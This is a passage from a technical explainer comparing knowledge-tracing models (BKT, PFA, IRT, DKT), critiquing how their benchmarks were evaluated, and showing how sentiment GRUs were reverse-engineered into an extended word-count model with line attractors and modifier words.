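| Learn | chance of learning it from one exercise | 0.10 |
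| Guess | chance of a correct answer without knowing it | 0.20 |
| Slip | chance of a wrong answer despite knowing it | 0.10 |

Suppose the student answers the first exercise correctly. The chance of knowing the skill and answering correctly was 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27, and the chance of a lucky guess was 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14. The probability that the student knew the skill is therefore 0.27 / 0.41, or 66%. The student may also have learned it from the exercise, which raises the estimate to 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.10, or 69%. Two more correct answers raise it to 92% and then 98%. If the first answer had been wrong, the estimate would have fallen to 15%.

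The software can let the student move on once the estimate passes a threshold, such as 95%. It can also use the estimate to predict the next answer. If the estimate is 69%, the chance of a correct answer is 0.69 × 0.90 + 0.31 × 0.20, or 68%.

Performance factors analysis (PFA) uses aggregation features instead. It is a logistic regression on c, the student's past correct answers on a skill, and f, the past wrong ones:

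P(correct) = σ(β + γc + ρf)

The parameter β measures how easy the skill is, and γ and ρ measure the effect of each success and failure. Like any model that uses only total counts, PFA ignores the order of the answers. Item response theory (IRT), which is older than both models, subtracts a question's difficulty from the student's ability and converts the result to a probability.

### A recurrent network with a large lead

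*Deep Knowledge Tracing* (Piech, Bassen and colleagues, 2015) replaced these parameters and counts with a recurrent network. Deep knowledge tracing (DKT) processes a student's exercises in order, across all skills. Each input encodes which exercise the student attempted and whether the answer was correct. The network then uses its hidden state to predict the chance of a correct answer on every exercise. The main version was an LSTM with 200 units.

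The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC) on two real datasets:

| Dataset | Students | Answers | Average success rate per exercise | BKT | DKT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan Academy, eighth-grade maths | 47,495 | 1.4 million | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Assistments, school maths | 15,931 | 526,000 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.86 |

The best earlier result on Assistments was 0.69, so Piech and colleagues reported a 25% gain (0.86 / 0.69).

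### Errors in the comparison

Part of the lead came from how Piech and colleagues measured it. In *How Deep is Knowledge Tracing?*, Khajah, Lindsey and Mozer (2016) ran BKT on the same Assistments data and got an AUC of 0.73, not 0.67. They could get close to 0.67 by calculating the AUC for each skill and averaging. Piech and colleagues' published code pools all skills for DKT, which usually gives a higher score, as micro AUC did for the hospital models.

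The data also contained duplicates, because the file listed a student's answer twice in a row when an Assistments exercise involved two skills. DKT could therefore use the answer in one row to "predict" the same answer in the next. BKT did not benefit because it puts each skill's answers in a separate sequence. *When is Deep Learning the Best Approach to Knowledge Tracing?* (Gervet, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) says that Xiong and colleagues reported the problem in 2016, and reproduces scores from their work of 0.63 for BKT, 0.73 for PFA and 0.75 for DKT. PFA, which uses simple counts of successes and failures, therefore closed 83% of the gap between BKT and DKT.

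In *Back to the basics*, Wilson, Karklin and colleagues (2016) found that duplicates made up about a quarter of the rows. Their own recurrent network matched the published 0.86 when the duplicates were included but lost its lead when they were removed. IRT models that re-estimate a student's ability after every answer did as well as the network or better on three datasets. The best of these models also assumed that questions from the same template or topic have similar difficulty.

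That comparison has its own weakness, because on the two larger datasets the network received only broader labels, such as the skill, while the IRT models could learn the difficulty of each question. Training the network on individual questions took too much computing. Wilson and colleagues, most of whom worked at Knewton, an adaptive-learning company, cared about computing costs as well as accuracy.

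### Giving BKT the network's advantages

Khajah and colleagues accepted that DKT still had a real lead over classic BKT and asked where it came from. A network for 50 skills has about 250,000 parameters, compared with 200 for BKT, so interpreting the weights directly was not promising. They instead listed four regularities that the network could use and BKT could not:

| Regularity | Why classic BKT misses it | Extension |
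|---|---|---|
| Recent answers are more informative | it assumes students never forget | forgetting |
| The order in which skills are mixed affects learning | it separates the skills | forgetting during other exercises |
| Some skills are similar | it treats each skill as unrelated | skill discovery |
| Some students are stronger overall | it has no measure of general ability | latent ability |

They checked two of these in the Assistments data before building anything. A decayed average of past answers, in which an answer loses half its weight after about five exercises, fitted the data better than classic BKT. A student's accuracy on earlier skills also correlated at 0.39 with accuracy on the next skill.

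Forgetting adds one parameter, the chance of losing a skill between exercises. In the example above, a student with ten correct answers in a row would have to make eight mistakes in a row before classic BKT's estimate fell below 50%. With a 10% chance of forgetting, one mistake is enough. The chance grows with each exercise on other skills in between, and two such exercises raise it from 10% to 1 − 0.9³, or 27%.

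Skill discovery groups exercises that students seem to learn together into one skill. Latent ability is a number estimated from each student's answers, and a higher value means a lower chance of a slip and a higher chance of a correct guess.

Khajah and colleagues tested the extensions on the two public datasets from the original study and two others. The extended model in the table has all three:

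| Dataset | Classic BKT | Extended BKT | DKT | Share of the gap closed | Most useful extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistments | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 77% | forgetting |
| Simulated students | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 138% | skill discovery |
| University statics course | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 67% | latent ability |
| School Spanish course | 0.83 | 0.846 | 0.836 | over 100% | little effect from any |

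The classic scores for statics and Spanish are rounded figures from Gervet and colleagues. DKT's lead on those two datasets is so small that the shares mean little. The Assistments result is more informative. Forgetting alone raised BKT to 0.83, and the other two extensions brought no further gain.

When skill discovery used individual Assistments exercises instead of the experts' skill labels, BKT reached 0.90 and overtook DKT. Khajah and colleagues acknowledge that DKT might have done equally well with the same labels. Duplicates may also have raised BKT's score, since two copies of an answer to one exercise would now fall in the same sequence, and the paper doesn't mention removing them. On a cleaned copy of the data, Gervet and colleagues found the two models still about equal but with much lower scores, 0.759 for extended BKT and 0.757 for DKT.

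Khajah and colleagues conclude that DKT's advantage lies in its flexibility and not in the discovery of new concepts. Their approach has practical advantages for anyone who wants a readable model. It works without access to the network's weights, and retraining the network doesn't invalidate the new parameters. The drawback is that researchers can test only the regularities they think of. (*On the Interpretability of Deep Learning Based Models for Knowledge Tracing* (2021) later examined the LSTM's internal behaviour directly.)

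The extensions' names may also mislead. A student is unlikely to forget a skill between two exercises a minute apart. Khajah and colleagues suggest that recent answers may be informative because attention varies, so a distracted student makes several mistakes close together. The "forgetting" parameter would then partly measure distraction. *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model* (2026) notes that researchers typically inspect such decay parameters informally and don't test whether the data can determine them.

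### Taking the advantages away from the network

Even if extended BKT matches DKT, the two may rely on different patterns. Montero, Arora and colleagues (2018), in *Does Deep Knowledge Tracing Model Interactions Among Skills?*, approached the question from the other side, by making the network more like BKT:

| Model | Assistments | Algebra tutor | Woot Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| BKT | 0.630 | 0.620 | 0.727 |
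| One network per skill | 0.733 | 0.771 | 0.745 |
| One network, each skill's answers read separately | 0.726 | 0.764 | 0.760 |
| One network, all answers read in order (standard DKT) | 0.809 | 0.818 | 0.745 |

Replacing BKT with a separate small network for each skill greatly improved predictions on the first two datasets, even though each network had no information about other skills. Sharing one network between skills made little difference. Letting the network read a student's answers on all skills in order improved predictions further, except on Woot Math, which has only ten broad skills. Montero and colleagues suspect that the mixed sequence helps mainly by showing how strong a student is overall. If so, a single number for ability might provide the same benefit, as Khajah and colleagues' extension assumes.

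The size of the first gain on Assistments is uncertain. Montero and colleagues took BKT's score of 0.630 from Xiong and colleagues. Khajah and colleagues got 0.73 for BKT on another copy of the data, which is almost the same as the single-skill networks' score.

### When counts win

Gervet and colleagues carried out a broader comparison on nine datasets. Their best logistic regression used the difficulty of each question and the number of correct and wrong answers, both on the relevant skill and overall. It put the counts on a logarithmic scale, so a tenth success adds less than a first. The last column takes PFA as the simple model and shows how much of DKT's lead these additions closed:

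| Dataset | Median students per question | Median answers per student | Logistic regression | DKT | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra I | 1 | 581 | 0.831 | 0.821 | over 100% |
| Bridge to Algebra | 4 | 1,373 | 0.803 | 0.790 | over 100% |
| Assistments 2009 | 10 | 32 | 0.772 | 0.757 | over 100% |
| Assistments 2012 | 22 | 59 | 0.751 | 0.771 | 80% |
| Assistments 2017 | 90 | 489 | 0.714 | 0.770 | 63% |
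| Statics | 136 | 635 | 0.819 | 0.829 | 93% |
| Squirrel AI | 137 | 154 | 0.765 | 0.772 | 96% |
| Spanish | 178 | 2,924 | 0.863 | 0.832 | PFA already ahead |
| Assistments 2015 | not given | 31 | 0.702 | 0.731 | 29% |

Logistic regression outperformed DKT when few students had tried each question, because DKT overfitted. On the Squirrel AI data, DKT did better only with more than about a million answers. It did worse on the Spanish data despite having many students per question. Its accuracy there stopped improving after about 1,000 answers per student, while the logistic regression continued to benefit from longer histories. A recurrent network can lose old information that a total count retains.

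New students showed the opposite pattern. On Squirrel AI, DKT came close to its best accuracy after 10 answers, while logistic regression needed 60. Gervet and colleagues couldn't explain this difference.

The order of answers also matters. On the statics and Assistments 2017 data, where students work through the material most sequentially, even a separate DKT for each skill beat logistic regression. But the Assistments 2017 data include repeated attempts at the same question, which logistic regression handled poorly. With first attempts only, DKT's lead shrank from 0.056 to 0.016.

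Aggregation features could capture much of this information if the model was flexible enough. Gervet and colleagues counted successes and attempts over the last hour, day, week and month, and over the whole history. These windows added almost nothing to logistic regression. A feed-forward network given the same features scored 0.761 on Assistments 2017 and 0.767 on Assistments 2012, closing 84% and 80% of the gap between logistic regression and DKT. The effect of recent mistakes may depend on the student's longer record, and a linear model can't represent that dependence unless an engineer adds the combination as a feature. Like Lipton and colleagues, Gervet and colleagues didn't test gradient-boosted trees.

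DKT also depended on human knowledge more than its original presentation suggested. On most datasets, it did best with experts' skill labels as inputs. With individual questions as inputs instead, its score on Assistments 2009 fell from 0.757 to 0.702.

### Knowledge tracing in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use both kinds of model. BKT remains in production in tutoring systems, according to *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model*, and *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) describes PFA as competitive with newer models in some settings. Transformers have become common, but *Ensuring Reliability in Programming Knowledge Tracing* (2026) cites evidence that simpler designs can match complex ones and warns that reported gains may depend on the experimental setup. In *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate* (2026), DKT and other specialised models predict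 students' answers better than large language models and cost less to run.

In *Practical Evaluation of Deep Knowledge Tracing Models for use in Learning Platforms* (Yamkovenko, Hogg and colleagues, 2025), Khan Academy researchers tested an LSTM on more than 100 million answers. On the last quarter of long student histories, the LSTM scored 0.79, a transformer 0.77 and IRT 0.74. The comparison gives the neural models an advantage, because they kept updating during that quarter while IRT's estimate of each student's ability stayed fixed. Wilson and colleagues' IRT models, by contrast, updated after every answer.

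The LSTM also had practical problems that the AUC did not show. At a threshold of 50%, it identified only 48% of wrong answers in the main validation data. Isolated mistakes were especially hard to predict, perhaps because many are random slips. Even after 50 answers, changing a student's latest answer from right to wrong, or the reverse, shifted the next prediction by about 6 to 10 percentage points.

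Yamkovenko and colleagues also invented a student who answered seven questions on ratios correctly and then seven on an unrelated skill incorrectly. The predicted success rate on ratios fell during the second set, whereas classic BKT would have left its ratios estimate unchanged. The prediction fell because the model infers general ability from all answers. This may improve predictions on average, but a teacher would find it hard to accept that mistakes about negative numbers had made a student worse at ratios.

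### What teachers and students can do with a mastery estimate

If BKT estimates a 92% chance that a student knows fractions and a 31% chance that they know decimals, the student can choose to practise decimals, and a teacher can group students who need the same help. Software can show the figures as progress bars. Course designers can also use the parameters to check exercises, since a high guess rate may mean that the exercises are too easy to answer without the skill, and a very low learning rate may mean that the exercises don't teach it.

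*Deep Knowledge Tracing is an implicit dynamic multidimensional item response theory model* (Vie and Kashima, 2023) shows that DKT resembles an item response theory model with many abilities that change over time. DKT's last step multiplies the hidden state by a set of weights for each exercise, then adds a constant that works like the exercise's easiness. But these abilities, like the units of any hidden state, have no names.

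DKT's predictions are more useful to a teacher than its state. *Extending Deep Knowledge Tracing* (2019) averages the predicted success rates on a skill's exercises to estimate how well each student knows it. The result is easy to read, but it measures expected performance, not knowledge. A student who knows nothing would score about 50% on true-or-false questions, and BKT can account for this with its guess parameter. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also report, in *Modifying Deep Knowledge Tracing for Multi-step Problems*, that DKT often gives inconsistent predictions for individual skills in live use, which makes it hard to decide when a student should move on.

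A better AUC doesn't solve that problem, because AUC depends only on how a model ranks its predictions. Suppose one model gives three students mastery scores of 0.97, 0.90 and 0.60, and another gives them 0.93, 0.80 and 0.55. The rankings are identical, but with a threshold of 0.95, one student moves on under the first model and none under the second. *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models* (2026) makes this point in a comparison of six models, including BKT, PFA and DKT. A company that replaces BKT with a recurrent network therefore needs to choose the threshold again.

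Gervet and colleagues suggest using the most accurate model to choose exercises and a readable one to improve the course. That seems reasonable for course designers, who can work separately from the live system. It works less well for students, who may see a progress bar showing that they have mastered fractions while the more accurate model keeps assigning fraction exercises.

### Duolingo's move from one number to forty

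Duolingo, the language-learning app, replaced a readable learner model with a recurrent network. *How Duolingo's AI Learns What You Need to Learn*, an IEEE Spectrum article by three people who worked on the system, called Birdbrain, describes the change. The first version, from 2020, was a logistic regression based on IRT. It stored one ability number per learner and estimated an exercise's difficulty by adding up the difficulty of its features, such as its vocabulary and format.

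After each answer, the first version adjusted its estimates of ability and difficulty in proportion to the prediction error, much as chess ratings are updated. If it had predicted a 20% chance of success and the learner succeeded, the error was 0.80 and the ability estimate rose sharply. If the learner succeeded after a prediction of 90%, the error was only 0.10. It was easy to understand why the ability estimate had changed, but that number couldn't show that a learner was good at the past tense and poor at the future tense.

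The second version uses an LSTM that compresses each learner's history into 40 numbers. In controlled tests, learners using it spent more time on exercises and reached harder material faster. Duolingo switched to it completely in May 2022. In IndiaAI's *Duolingo's Klinton Bicknell on AI creating high quality learning experiences*, Bicknell, the company's research head, also describes the model as a recurrent network.

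Some of the gains may come from changes other than the hidden state. The new version also updated within minutes instead of once a day, and it received data from unfinished lessons, which make up about 20% of the lessons learners start. The article doesn't give the size of the improvement or separate the effects of these changes.

Duolingo has less use for a mastery estimate than a maths tutor does. One language exercise can involve vocabulary, tense and gender together, so dividing the course into skills works less well. The app mainly needs the probability of a correct answer, so that it can choose exercises of suitable difficulty. Still, the tense example suggests an intermediate model that keeps a separate ability score for each tense and type of exercise, updated by the same readable rule. Duolingo doesn't say in its accounts whether it tested such a model against the LSTM.

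## Review sentiment: rebuilding a GRU as an extended word-count model

Khajah and colleagues explained much of deep knowledge tracing's lead by guessing what the network might have learned. Two studies of networks that classify reviews as positive or negative examined the hidden state instead. The researchers found two mechanisms in it, and adding these to a word-count model closed about 90% of the gap to a GRU on Yelp reviews. Wang and colleagues proposed this kind of extraction for prefetching.

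A review, like a user log, is a sequence of events, with one word per event. The usual simple model, called bag of words, gives each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in the review. "Delicious" might have a weight of +1.8 and "awful" −2.5. Like PFA's counts of right and wrong answers, the total doesn't depend on order.

### Fixed points and the two Jacobians

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) studied LSTMs, GRUs, update gate RNNs and plain tanh networks trained on Yelp reviews, IMDB film reviews, and single sentences from film reviews.

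A network updates its state h on input x by h′ = F(h, x). A fixed point is a state h* that stays the same when the input is zero, so F(h*, 0) = h*. For the decayed counts in the first section, the only fixed point with a = 0.5 is 0, because any other count shrinks toward 0. With a = 1, every value is a fixed point, and a count of 3 stays at 3 until the next access. A network with a line of fixed points can therefore store a number.

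A trained LSTM or GRU has no simple formula for its fixed points, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues searched for them numerically. They took a state the network had visited while reading, measured how far one update with zero input moved it, and adjusted the state until the update hardly moved it. Repeating this from many starting states gave about 500 approximate fixed points for each network.

They then linearised each network, which means replacing F near a fixed point with a straight-line approximation. If Δh is the state's distance from the fixed point, then

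Δh′ ≈ J_rec Δh + J_inp x

J_rec and J_inp are Jacobians, which are tables of slopes. The recurrent Jacobian, J_rec, gives the change in each unit's next value for a small change in each unit's current value. The input Jacobian, J_inp, does the same for a small change in each input.

A one-unit network with the update h′ = tanh(0.9h + 0.5x) has a fixed point at zero when x = 0. The slope of tanh is 1 there, so the recurrent Jacobian is 0.9 and the input Jacobian is 0.5. If the state is 1 instead, the slope is only 0.49 and the input Jacobian falls to 0.24, so the same input has about half as much effect. A recurrent network can use this dependence on the state to let one word change the effect of the next.

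The recurrent Jacobian also determines how long the network retains information. Near a fixed point, the state's movement splits into separate directions, and the distance from the fixed point along each one is multiplied by its own factor λ at every step. The time constant, 1 / |ln λ|, is the number of steps after which 37% of the original distance remains. A factor of 0.9 gives a time constant of 9.5 steps, and 0.999 gives about 1,000.

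### A line that stores a running total

In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the hidden state. The fixed points lay along a line that matched the direction the readout used. When the state was off the line, it quickly moved back, but it could rest at any point on the line. Researchers call such a line a line attractor.

The time constant along the line was about 1,000 words. The next two slowest directions had time constants of about 100 words, and the others had shorter ones. An average Yelp review has about 175 words, so by the end of the review, the first word still has about 84% of its original effect along the line.

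Positive words such as "amazing" moved the state one way along the line, negative words such as "horrible" moved it the other way, and neutral words hardly moved it. A word had a similar effect wherever the state was on the line, so the state's position was a running total of word sentiment. The LSTM had learned the same aggregation feature that the bag-of-words model uses. Someone looking at single units would probably have missed this, because the units' values looked inscrutable over the course of a review.

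Maheswaranathan and colleagues found much the same mechanism in all four designs and on all three datasets, although the plain tanh network trained on Yelp also had an unstable oscillation. On IMDB, none of these networks did better than bag of words, which classified 88.53% of reviews correctly. Those networks may have learned little more than the running total.

The linear approximation was good enough to describe the LSTM but not to replace it. Its error was about 10% after one word and accumulated over a whole review, so the linearised LSTM classified reviews much less accurately than the original. A linear model trained directly on the reviews came within about 3 percentage points of the LSTM's accuracy. Engineers who find a mechanism in this way should therefore build a new model around it and train it on the original data.

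### Why word order still matters

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, looked for what the running total leaves out. Their GRU classified 95.84% of Yelp test reviews correctly, compared with 93.57% for a bag-of-words model. Shuffling the words within each review lowered the GRU's accuracy by about 4 points, but would not have changed the accuracy of a pure running total.

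The 4-point fall is larger than the GRU's 2.27-point lead over bag of words. Shuffling breaks up phrases such as "not bad", but it can also create misleading ones by moving "not" in front of a word it didn't originally modify. The fall therefore probably overstates how much the GRU gains from word order.

To see how a network might handle such phrases, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo invented a small language. Its ordinary words were worth between −2 and +2. One modifier, like "extremely", doubled the value of the next word, and another, like "not", reversed the sign of the next four. They trained networks to output the running total after each word.

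A GRU trained on this language again had a line attractor, but the modifiers pushed the state off the line instead of along it. The state stayed off the line for as long as each modifier applied, which was one step after "extremely" and four steps after "not". While the state was off the line, the input Jacobian was different, so the next word had a different effect on the total.

### Finding the modifier words

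For real reviews, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo didn't know in advance which words acted as modifiers. They tested the 10,000 most common words in the Yelp data:

1. Start from a state on the line and compute the input Jacobian there.
2. Feed the GRU one word and compute the input Jacobian at the new state.
3. Subtract the first Jacobian from the second and measure the size of the difference.

Most words produced a small difference. The words above the threshold included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", but also "zero", "two", "worst" and "poisoning". The number words make sense in a Yelp review, where "stars" means little by itself but "zero stars" and "five stars" are clear verdicts.

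Maheswaranathan and Sussillo measured how each modifier changed the effects of 100 positive and 100 negative words, because the size of the difference doesn't show what a modifier does. "The" changed almost nothing. After "extremely", positive words became more positive and negative words more negative. After "not", positive words became less positive and negative words less negative.

They then collected the states that followed each modifier and looked for the main directions in which these states differed, excluding the direction of the line. Two directions explained 96.2% of the variation. Negators such as "not" and "never" lay on one side of this two-dimensional modifier subspace, and intensifiers such as "extremely" and "very" on the other.

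The state drifted back to the line after each modifier. The average time constant was 2.6 words in one direction and 4.3 in the other. With a time constant of 4.3 words, 79% of the displacement remains after one word, 31% after five and 10% after ten. People who mark by hand how far a negation extends find similar lengths.

The two directions along which the hidden state varied most revealed the line but didn't contain the pushes from modifiers. A researcher who keeps only the directions with the most variation may therefore discard the modifier subspace, which is what makes the network better than a simple count.

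Maheswaranathan and Sussillo also tested whether the GRU relied on the subspace. For this test, they defined the subspace by three directions, and after every word they removed the part of the state that lay in it. The GRU could still add up positive and negative words, but "not" and "extremely" stopped having an effect, and accuracy fell about as much as it did with shuffled words. Removing three random directions had almost no effect. This is stronger evidence that the GRU uses the subspace than finding information about modifiers in the state, because a network can store information it doesn't use.

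### Extra weight for the first and last words

The GRU also gave more weight to the beginning and end of a review. Its learned starting state was far from the line and had much the same effect as "extremely", so the first words counted for more until the state reached the line. When the researchers removed this effect, test accuracy fell by 0.17 percentage points, or 68 reviews.

A different mechanism gave extra weight to the end of a review. Each positive or negative word had a large immediate effect on the prediction, and this effect shrank to its lasting value over about 50 words, so the effects of the final words did not have time to shrink fully. Adding 50 blank inputs to the end of each review removed the extra weight and lowered test accuracy by 0.05 points, or 20 reviews. Both effects are small, but they show how precisely this kind of analysis can separate the parts of a network's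 behaviour.

### Deriving the extended word-count model

While the state is on the line, a word x changes the GRU's score by roughly

β(x) = w · J_inp x

where w is the readout. This is one fixed number per word, just as in bag of words. After a modifier, the input Jacobian changes. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found that they could approximate the new Jacobian by adding a few fixed tables to the old one, each multiplied by the state's distance from the line in one direction:

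J_inp (after modifier) ≈ J_inp (on the line) + s₁A₁ + s₂A₂ + s₃A₃

One table captured 83% of the variation in the input Jacobian across modifiers, two captured 96% and three captured 98%. Multiplying by the readout turns each table into another list of word weights, so a word's effect becomes

β(x) + s₁β₁(x) + s₂β₂(x) + s₃β₃(x)

The distances s shrink as the state returns to the line. The extended model replaces them with a decaying exponential, which doesn't require a hidden state. Each modifier m has a strength αₘ and a time constant τₘ. If the modifier occurred k words ago, its current strength is αₘ exp(−k/τₘ). The model adds up these current strengths for all earlier modifiers and uses the total in place of each s. The review's score is the sum of all the word effects plus a constant.

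The sum of strengths is a decayed count of modifiers, like the decayed counts of app visits in the first section, except that each kind of modifier has its own weight and rate of decay. This count changes the weights of later words, whereas an ordinary aggregation feature would add directly to the score.

The published formula uses three lists of modifier weights, but a single list containing their sums would give the same predictions. Each modifier has only one strength and one time constant, which apply to all three lists, so the model always adds β₁, β₂ and β₃ together in equal proportions.

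The following weights are invented, and use that single list:

| Word | Ordinary weight | Modifier weight | Strength as a modifier | Time constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | +1.5 | +3.0 | none | none |
| bad | −2.0 | −3.2 | none | none |
| not | −0.1 | 0 | −1.0 | 4 words |
| extremely | 0 | 0 | +0.5 | 2 words |

In "not bad", the word "bad" comes one word after "not", whose current strength is −1.0 × exp(−1/4) = −0.78. The effect of "bad" is therefore −2.0 + (−0.78 × −3.2) = +0.49. Adding −0.1 for "not" itself gives +0.39, a mildly positive score. The table compares the two models on this and other phrases, with a weight of zero for "at" and "all":

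| Phrase | Bag of words | Extended model |
|---|---|---|
| not bad | −2.10 | +0.39 |
| extremely bad | −2.00 | −2.97 |
| good, not bad | −0.60 | +1.89 |
| bad, not good | −0.60 | −2.94 |
| not at all bad | −2.10 | −0.59 |

"Good, not bad" and "bad, not good" contain the same words, so bag of words gives them the same score. The last row shows a weakness of the extended model. By the time it reaches "bad", the strength of "not" has fallen to −0.47, and the phrase gets a negative score. The model accounts for how many words ago a modifier occurred, but it has no grammar for determining which word the modifier applies to.

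### Results on Yelp and IMDB

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo trained several versions of the model directly on the reviews, each with up to 400 modifiers. In the simplest version with modifier words, a modifier scales the ordinary weights of the words after it. Other versions learn separate modifier weights, or treat the beginning and end of a review as two more modifiers. The parameter counts below assume the Yelp vocabulary of 90,000 words, and the last column measures the share of the gap between bag of words and the GRU:

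| Model | Added parameters | Yelp accuracy | IMDB accuracy | Share of the gap closed, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0 | 93.57% | 89.47% | 0% |
| Start and end, ordinary weights | 4 | 93.99% | 89.57% | 19% |
| Start and end, separate weights | 180,004 | 94.37% | 89.60% | 35% |
| Modifier words, ordinary weights | 800 | 94.76% | 89.90% | 52% |
| Modifier words, separate weights | 270,800 | 95.40% | 90.68% | 81% |
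| Modifier words, start and end, separate weights | 450,804 | 95.63% | 90.75% | 91% |
| GRU | not comparable | 95.84% | 89.63% | 100% |
| LSTM | not comparable | 95.05% | 91.59% | 65% |

Out of 1,000 Yelp reviews, bag of words misclassifies about 64, the full extended model 44 and the GRU 42. The full model also does better than the LSTM on Yelp.

The IMDB results are less clear. The GRU leads bag of words by only 0.16 points, and the full extended model outperforms the GRU by 1.12. The LSTM performs best, and the extended model closes 60% of the gap between it and bag of words. The LSTM may have learned something that the analysis of the Yelp GRU didn't find. It may also have benefited from better tuning, since the best LSTM in the 2019 study scored only 86.93% on IMDB.

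Maheswaranathan and Sussillo don't report how often the extended model and the GRU misclassify the same reviews, so their errors may still differ as much as the fraud models' errors did.

### How simple is the extended model?

The full model has six weights for each word, or about 540,000 for Yelp. Combining the three lists of modifier weights would reduce this to four per word, or about 360,000. Nobody can review that many weights, although a reader can still follow how the model scores a given sentence. The clinical models in the hospital study had fewer parameters and were already hard to call readable.

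The version with 800 added parameters is a better example of a readable model. It closes half of the gap, and each of its 400 modifiers has one strength and one time constant, so an analyst could review them all in an afternoon. If "poisoning" had a strange strength, the analyst could look up reviews that contain the word. Engineers who want a readable model might reasonably use this version and accept about 9 more errors per 1,000 reviews than the full model makes.

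Counting phrases might have worked as well as analysing the GRU. A bag-of-words model can treat "not bad" as a single item with its own weight, and this was common practice long before 2020. Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015), in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, trained logistic regression on counts of the 500,000 most common phrases of up to five words. The model classified 95.64% of Yelp reviews correctly, almost exactly the extended model's score. Joulin, Grave and colleagues (2016), in *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification*, reached 95.7% with a linear model of words and word pairs that took three seconds for each pass through the training data.

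Maheswaranathan and Sussillo took their Yelp data from Zhang, Zhao and LeCun's paper but may have split it differently, since their figures imply about 40,000 test reviews instead of 38,000. Comparisons between the two papers are therefore approximate, but a baseline that counted phrases instead of single words would have reduced the GRU's lead to around 0.2 points, leaving very little to explain. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo mention that word pairs improve bag of words but don't include them among their baselines.

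The extended model has an advantage over phrase counts because it learns one strength for "never" and applies it to every word that follows. A phrase-count model needs separate weights for "never bad", "never rude" and "never disappointing", and can't learn a weight for a phrase that is missing from its training data. The analysis also explains how the GRU works, which even an accurate phrase-count model can't do.

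The GRU wasn't the most accurate network for this task either. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Categorization* (2016) reports a 2.90% error rate on Yelp, or 97.10% accuracy, for a network that processes short stretches of text. Measured against that network, the extended model closes 58% of the gap. The same caution about differently divided data applies.

### The same analysis on other tasks

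A network needs only one main total to classify sentiment as positive or negative. Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, applied the analysis to tasks with more classes. In networks that sorted news stories into three topics, the fixed points formed a triangle in a plane, and each topical word moved the state towards one corner.

A plane is enough for three topics because the network has to track only the differences between their totals. Totals of 5, 3 and 2 lead to the same choice as totals of 6, 4 and 3. In general, N separate classes need up to N − 1 dimensions. Star ratings from one to five needed only two dimensions, because neighbouring ratings share much of their vocabulary. Aitken and colleagues could predict these shapes from how often each word occurs in each class, so before training a network, an engineer could estimate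 how many totals it will track.

Other networks have less regular structures. In *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026) studied small networks that identify what a user wants from a voice assistant, such as a weather forecast or a song. With seven intents, the hidden states typically varied in four or five dimensions instead of the expected six. They found a few separate stable points and some saddle points, which attract the state from some directions and repel it in others, but no continuous line or surface of fixed points.

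They also tested a GRU on airline enquiries, about 74% of which concerned flights. It classified 93.7% of enquiries correctly but failed on every enquiry about meals, for which it had only six training examples. Common types of enquiry had clearly separate regions in the hidden state, while most rare types merged into a single region. A similar problem could arise with fraud or rare diagnoses, where understanding how the model represents common cases may not help much in understanding how it represents the cases it is meant to find.

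Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021) point out in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* that a researcher doing this analysis often can't tell which fixed point to use for a given state. To avoid this problem and the accumulation of errors, they train a second system alongside the recurrent network. It selects a suitable point at each step and keeps the linear approximation close to the network. Like Wu and colleagues' penalty on long decision paths, this method changes the network during training, so it can't explain a model that a company has already deployed.

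Networks can also keep a running total without a line attractor. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, trained networks to add up one of two noisy signals while ignoring the other. All 40 networks they trained in the usual way stored the total along lines of fixed points. They then trained new networks with a penalty for resembling an ordinary one. These also learned the task, but their states oscillated and no line held the total. Ordinary training seems to favour the solution that is easier to interpret, at least on simple tasks, but researchers have to check each network.

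*The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, a 2026 survey, describes evidence that networks trained on the same task have very different weights but the same arrangement of fixed points. If so, engineers who retrain a GRU can expect to find a line attractor again, although they will have to locate its new direction. The networks still differ in some respects. In *Analyzing Populations of Neural Networks via Dynamical Model Embedding*, Cotler, Tai and colleagues (2023) trained a single network to imitate many sentiment networks. They could tell from its settings for each sentiment network whether that network was a GRU or a plain tanh network and how much training data it had received.

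Researchers have used related methods outside text classification. In *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms* (2020), Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and Metz examined networks that had learned to train other networks and found that they used familiar techniques, such as momentum, which averages recent steps. *Understanding How Encoder-Decoder Architectures Attend* (2021) covers translation-style networks with attention and separates each hidden state into a part that depends on the position in the sequence and a part that depends on the input word.

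### Obstacles in user logs

Applying the analysis to a model such as Facebook's prefetching GRU would be harder for several reasons. The first is that the GRU takes the time between sessions as an input, whereas words have no meaningful gaps between them. A state that stays fixed when sessions are an hour apart may drift when they are a day apart, so engineers would need to repeat the search for several typical gaps and compare the results. A modifier's effect might also fade with the number of sessions, the hours that pass, or both, so the extended model would need a decay that depends on the gap.

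Another difficulty is that zero input represents an uninformative word in the sentiment networks, but it matches no real event in session data, because every session has a context and an access flag. An average session could replace the zero input, though the fixed points might depend on that choice, as TimeSHAP's attributions depend on the replacement event.

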